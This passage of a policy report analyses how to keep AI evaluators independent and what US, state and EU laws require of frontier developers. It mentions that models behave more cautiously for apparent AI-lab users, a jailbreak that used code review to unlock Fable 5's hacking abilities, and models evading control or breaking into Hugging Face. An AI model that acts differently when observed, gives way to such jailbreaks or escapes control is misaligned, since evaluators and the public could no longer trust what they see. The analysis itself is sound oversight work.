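| Audits of auditors | The assumption that nobody will check | Any ties the checkers have themselves |

A pooled fund could collect a fee from every large developer, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing power, and let a board distribute the money. If five developers each contributed $40 million and one withdrew over a critical report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, but the evaluator who wrote the report need not lose anything. The board would have to be independent of the developers, who could otherwise agree to cut funding to the evaluators who criticise them most. Government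 funding would avoid that problem, but a government that wants AI companies to invest may not want alarming reports about them. Groves and colleagues note that Britain's prime minister has urged regulators to support economic growth.

Evaluators can get some protection without a fund. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required customers to pay for ratings upfront. A developer could likewise pay the whole fee before an evaluation starts and give up the right to cancel. The evaluator would then no longer risk losing her current contract, though she would still want the next one.

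If a public body assigned evaluators, a company could not choose the one most likely to please it. This would bring D in the earlier formula close to zero, because a critical report would no longer affect who gets the next job. Random assignment works best when many evaluators can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of specialised private AI evaluators, often focused on particular risks, and a few government agencies. A random draw that sent a biosecurity group to look for scheming would be useless, and a draw between two qualified groups would be easy to predict. The public body could instead choose the evaluator itself and publish its reasons.

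Accreditation is an official check that an organisation is competent to do assessments, and certification is the equivalent for individuals. Interest in both grew after the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which AI companies agreed to outside assessment of their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they begin, use defined criteria, submit to independent quality review, and avoid judging controls they helped design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from such rules, but her description of the accord's gaps is fair.

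Professionals in the field are more cautious. The 15 people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should accredit whom. Some thought standards make assessments more consistent, while others had found that they narrow what an assessor looks at. Groves and colleagues conclude that accreditation and certification are "not a silver bullet", and recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. The Gujarat case supports their caution, since the auditors there were certified when they filed false reports. Accreditation can keep out assessors who lack the necessary skills, but it gives skilled ones no new reason to be honest unless someone checks them.

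A *cooling-off period* stops an evaluator from joining a company for some time after evaluating it, or from evaluating a former employer too soon after leaving it. A one-year period would make it harder for a company to reward a favourable report with a job. The evaluator gives up a possible salary, so her employer may have to pay her more to accept the rule.

Liability would let people who relied on a negligent report sue the evaluator. This would increase what the evaluator loses if someone exposes an omission, but a large penalty has little effect if exposure is very unlikely. Liability could also drive small non-profits out of the field or make their reports too cautious to be useful. A sensible compromise is to hold evaluators liable for dishonesty and for claiming tests they didn't run, but not for every harm a model later causes.

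Checking the evaluators' work raises q, the chance of exposure. For AI, a second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same saved version of the model, and reread a sample of the transcripts without seeing the first team's verdict. An evaluator who skewed ten results would have an 89% chance that at least one was repeated (1 − 0.8¹⁰). For a single skewed result the chance would be only 20%, so the second team should always repeat the tests on which a release decision depends. In Gujarat, the engineers who did the checking came from colleges that never audited factories of that kind, so they were not competing for the same customers. The second team in AI should also come from an organisation that does not compete with the first for customers.

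Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder to copy. It makes sense when they report a success rate that a second team can measure again. But if they report a judgement such as "the risk is low", it would reward them for guessing the checker's opinion and discourage the disagreements that make a second opinion useful.

Repeated tests also share a weakness with the factory audits, whose dates the factories knew in advance. Krywko reports that Transluce found frontier models adapting their behaviour to who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An evaluator using an employee's account might therefore see somewhat better behaviour than the public does. At least some checks should use accounts that look like ordinary customers'.

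The arrangement closest to the Gujarat experiment would combine a common fund, a public body that chooses the evaluators, and a separate team that repeats part of their work. Developers would still control access, which only a contract or a law can change.

### Too few people to do the work

All these remedies require enough qualified evaluators. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. According to Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Barnes said that hiring was the main limit on METR's work and that rapidly rising pay at AI companies made hiring harder.

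The shortage makes strict independence harder to achieve. A rule that barred anyone who had worked for any AI company in the past two years would exclude many of the people who know how training runs go wrong. A better rule would bar evaluators only from judging companies where they have recently worked or still own shares. Someone who has left OpenAI could then examine Anthropic's models, although she might have to be careful with her former employer's secrets. Back-checks also need extra people. If a second team repeats a fifth of the work, the field needs roughly a fifth more testing time, and some of it must come from organisations that do not compete with the first team.

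More money would help if it went into training people. The sums that Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend could pay for many new evaluators, but if they all train at Accenture, they will learn the work inside one commercial relationship. Groves and colleagues recommend that governments include assurance in national skills programmes. Universities and government institutes could train people who then move between evaluation organisations, as accountants do between firms.

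In the meantime, developers could use scarce evaluators more carefully. If IT auditors checked access controls and incident logs, specialists would be free to look for deception or dangerous knowledge of biology. The medicines chatbot needs a pharmacist who speaks Swahili, and such pharmacists are far more common than experts in scheming. The pharmacist's independence would also be easier to protect, because she already has a job that does not depend on any AI company.

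## What laws and governments can require

An AI developer can usually decide who examines its models, what they see and whether to act on what they find. By December 2026 several laws had begun to limit that freedom, and a bill in the US Congress would limit it further. These measures differ most in whether they give outsiders a legal right to inspect and whether anyone can then require the developer to make changes.

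In the table, a "framework" is a developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The American laws apply to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a threshold only a few companies have reached.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What outsiders may see | Who appoints them | Publication | Power to order repair | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
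| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers with revenue above $500m a year | All materials they reasonably need | Developer | Redacted audit report | None | Fines of up to $1m, then up to $3m |
| California SB 53 (since 2026), New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same developers | No right of access | Developer, if it wants any | Framework; reports on new models | None | Fines of up to $1m for a first violation |
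| FRONTIER Act (bill): audits | Over three years, revenue above $50m and AI spending of at least $1bn | Materials, staff and systems | Developer | Redacted audit report | Court order to follow the framework | Up to $1m a day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): verification | Over three years, revenue above $5bn and AI spending of at least $10bn | The same, plus continuing monitoring | Developer, from a licensed list | Redacted assessment | Emergency suspension or restriction | Up to $1m a day; $10m a day for defying an emergency order |
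| White House accord | Six companies | No published terms | Company | No published terms | None | No penalty |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | The model, before release | Developer | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | None of its own | Must show compliance with the AI Act another way |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | The model and its source code | European Commission | No general duty to publish findings | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

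### State laws: from disclosure to audit

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Both require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but a developer that used none could probably comply by saying so. DLA Piper (2026) considers these two laws and the Illinois law very similar, except for the Illinois audits. California and New York have no equivalent to those audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

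Illinois adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The Act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a developer could hire a business partner, as Anthropic has done with Accenture for its embedded evaluations.

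The auditor has a right to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, and to any other materials she reasonably needs. The developer can make her read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes. She then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish the report within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction. This power to redact is narrower than Anthropic's power over METR's findings, which covered any non-public information. However, the Act guarantees state officials only the redacted report, so the auditor and the developer may be the only ones who read all of it.

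The main weakness is that the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether a company's framework is adequate. If a company promises to test each model with 50 questions about biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that it asked them, but she does not have to assess whether 50 are enough. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it some reason to keep its promises but also a reason to promise little.

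The Illinois fines are small for large developers. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, the maximum fine for a first violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while the maximum EU fine would equal about 11 days. Only the Illinois Attorney General can seek the state's fines, and the Act gives people harmed by a violation no new right to sue.

The Act is also limited to catastrophes. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain harmful acts by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. A medicines chatbot that recommends triple doses for children, one family at a time, would not qualify.

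Even serious failures of control may fall outside the duty to report incidents. Illinois counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would probably not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified under a separate provision on models that deceive their developer, depending on what the agents did. The federal bill does not require an injury.

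Illinois requires developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries could alert officials to a danger before a model is released. The same law protects employees who report dangers, but only those whose job is to deal with safety incidents. An embedded evaluator employed by another organisation would apparently not be protected.

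### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a similar annual audit nationwide and add a more thorough review for the largest developers. These companies would have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. Like Illinois auditors, the verifier would check whether a company followed its plan, but it would also judge whether the plan was good enough. The bill defines "good enough" as reducing risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard would be hard to apply because the verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

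The verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time. This would prevent a company from negotiating changes to a critical report before officials saw it. Once the company received the report, the following deadlines would apply:

- within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it has done or will do about each recommended correction;
- within another 7 days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate;
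- within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

If new information undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to submit a supplementary report. Federal officials could see unredacted reports on request and review redactions that seemed too broad. They could also order an extra assessment to check whether the company had made the corrections.

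These provisions would supply much of the duty to respond that voluntary evaluations lack, but the company would only have to say what it intended to do. The bill does not expressly require the company to carry out the verifier's recommendations, and the penalties in the verification section do not cover a failure to do so. However, the company must follow its framework, and the US Attorney General can ask a court to enforce this. If the framework promised to correct serious weaknesses, a court could hold the company to that promise. Whether frameworks had to include such a promise would depend largely on how the Department of Commerce wrote the minimum requirements for them.

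In September 2026, OpenAI backed parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. OpenAI could still oppose the rest of the bill.

The bill is not law. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan listed no further action as of early September. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

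If the bill does pass, it could displace the state laws. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A single national audit would spare companies several overlapping ones. But Congress could stop the Illinois audits before they began, and a later administration could then enforce the federal ones weakly. The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general bring their own cases under the federal law.

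### The White House accord

In the accord of September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made a set of promises that originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

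The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards the auditors might check. This could work well if the auditors help find gaps in the standards, although they would then be judging rules they had helped to write. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor saw little and published nothing.

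The accord's advantage is that it can take effect sooner than the legal requirements. Illinois does not require developers to hire an auditor until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would allow a year after enactment before the first compliance audit. If the six companies publish their auditors' terms of access and redaction, outsiders will at least be able to compare them. Without those terms, outsiders can learn very little about a company's safety from the fact that it has hired an auditor.

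### What the European Union can require

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice must normally also get an outside evaluation before release, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can find no qualified evaluator.

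These exceptions came out of a dispute with industry. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued that the Code should require outside assessment by default and make an exception only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. They pointed out that EU law already requires third-party assessment for syringes and boilers. They also argued that small companies would benefit most, because they cannot demand safety certificates from a giant supplier. The final Code adopted the default but added the exception for similar models. That exception saves work on minor updates, but the developer initially decides whether a model is similar enough.

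A company can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but it must still comply with the Act. The Commission's powers come from the Act and apply to signatories and non-signatories alike:

- *Information.* Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents from a provider.
- *Evaluation.* If the documents are insufficient to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
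- *Measures.* Article 93 lets it request that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- *Fines.* Article 101 lets it fine a provider that withholds information, denies access or ignores a requested measure.

A company that ignores a request from the Commission can face a very large fine. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. This lets the company propose a repair that its engineers think will work and gives the public an enforceable commitment.

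All these powers apply now. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Outsiders can also prompt an investigation. Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Neither the panel nor an appointed evaluator depends on the developer for work. This avoids the conflict of interest that remains in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, where the developer hires its own examiner. But the Commission still needs enough specialists who can run experiments with the source code and other access it can demand.

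### Approval that gives some legal protection

The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations come from a broader proposal that the think tank Fathom has promoted. Fathom's Shana Mansbach described the proposal in a panel discussion summarised in Digital Watch Observatory's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). The government would define outcomes, such as child safety or keeping models under control, and authorise private organisations to test for them. A developer that passed would get a *rebuttable presumption* that it had met a heightened standard of care. If someone later sued, the court would assume that the developer had been careful unless the injured person showed otherwise.

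Mansbach argues that governments are too slow and have too few technical experts to write detailed rules for AI. Private verifiers could update their tests as models changed, and competition might push them to improve. She expects developers to take part because approval would clarify their liability, help them get insurance and reassure customers. A school official choosing a chatbot, for example, could look for a verifier's seal instead of judging the model herself.

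The other panellists raised problems. Hiroki Hibuka of Kyoto University doubted that executives would pay for verification without a clear economic benefit, and suggested that governments could create one by buying only verified AI. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, said that existing tests are narrow and quickly go out of date. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also describes assessment as an open technical and policy challenge, because it is notoriously hard to build tests that measure what assessors intend.

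The legal protection makes weak tests more harmful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer faces claims of $100 million a year and approval reduces its chance of losing them from 40% to 20%. Approval would be worth $20 million a year to the developer even if the test had no effect on safety. If developers can choose their verifier, they have a strong reason to pick a lenient one. The presumption also puts a heavier burden on the injured person, who knows much less about the model than the company does.

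A narrow presumption would avoid some of this. It could apply only to the risks and model version that the verifier tested, and lapse when the model changed or the developer learned of a serious flaw. Approval of a model's safeguards against biological weapons would then not help the company in a lawsuit over a child's medicine.

The FRONTIER Act gives the developer no such protection and instead protects the verifier. If a catastrophe occurred, people could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would risk assessing a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But this immunity would also cover ordinary carelessness, so the main sanction would be losing the licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if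 models the verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to put every serious concern in writing.

Several states are preparing for such organisations. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Virginia has told a state commission to recommend a licensing law, and California has passed measures to develop standards and create a register of AI auditors. California would bar unregistered people from offering or conducting AI audits. This could keep out incompetent firms, but if regulators defined "audit" too broadly, it could also stop volunteers such as the pharmacist who found the chatbot's wrong doses.

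### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could force a leading model off the market without any of these laws. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States.

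Anthropic shut the models down for Americans because it saw no other way to comply immediately with the directive, which did not order that step. The directive used export controls, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the directive.

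The concern was a jailbreak that might let users get past Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic said that the letter contained no details, that officials had provided only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but it described the technique specifically enough for others to dispute.

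The government first let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, it lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that exports no longer needed a licence.

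By then Anthropic had added a new classifier. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* attributes the technique to a report by Amazon and says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop a different attack. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic adds that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old ones, the case for cutting off hundreds of millions of people looks weaker.

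An outside finding led to a repair in less than three weeks, much faster than most voluntary processes. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities early access to future models and to work with other companies on a common scale for jailbreaks. But a government could easily use the same power to punish a company for other reasons. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, notes that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over the military use of its models, and that some observers saw the directive as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Without a published standard or the government's evidence, outsiders had little basis for choosing between these explanations.

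Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by law. Under the FRONTIER Act, which would create such a process, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on new findings. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

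These safeguards might not have helped much in the Fable case. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The government would have up to 30 days to decide a company's request for a hearing, so the 18-day restriction could have ended before any judge or hearing officer ruled on it. The bill would make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might try to avoid the process by giving another reason, such as the risk that a foreign government could obtain the technology.

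### Between inspection and repair

Illinois law gives an auditor the right to inspect a company but gives nobody the power to make the company fix what the auditor finds, so a known danger can remain in place. In the Fable case, the government could cut off access but had shown the company little evidence from any inspection. Using such a power without much evidence can impose large costs over a danger that turns out to be minor.

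The FRONTIER Act would connect the two powers only in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. If it instead found a serious weakness that was unlikely to cause a disaster soon, it could declare the company's response inadequate three weeks after the company received the report, and the government would have that opinion within another nine days. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report, but not the opinion. Officials could order another assessment or argue in court that the company had broken its framework, but they could not order the repair themselves.

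Congress could fill this gap with a power like the one in Article 93, which lets the Commission request a specific reduction in risk before it considers a recall. An order under this power could require the company to limit access or add monitoring by a set date, and to keep those measures in place until an outside party has tested the repair with new attacks.

The gap is wider for ordinary harms. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to apply consumer protection law to companies that deploy AI, so a state could probably stop the medicines chatbot from giving wrong doses in Swahili. But none of the American instruments in the table would let the state make the developer retrain the model, even if other medical services were giving parents the same wrong doses.
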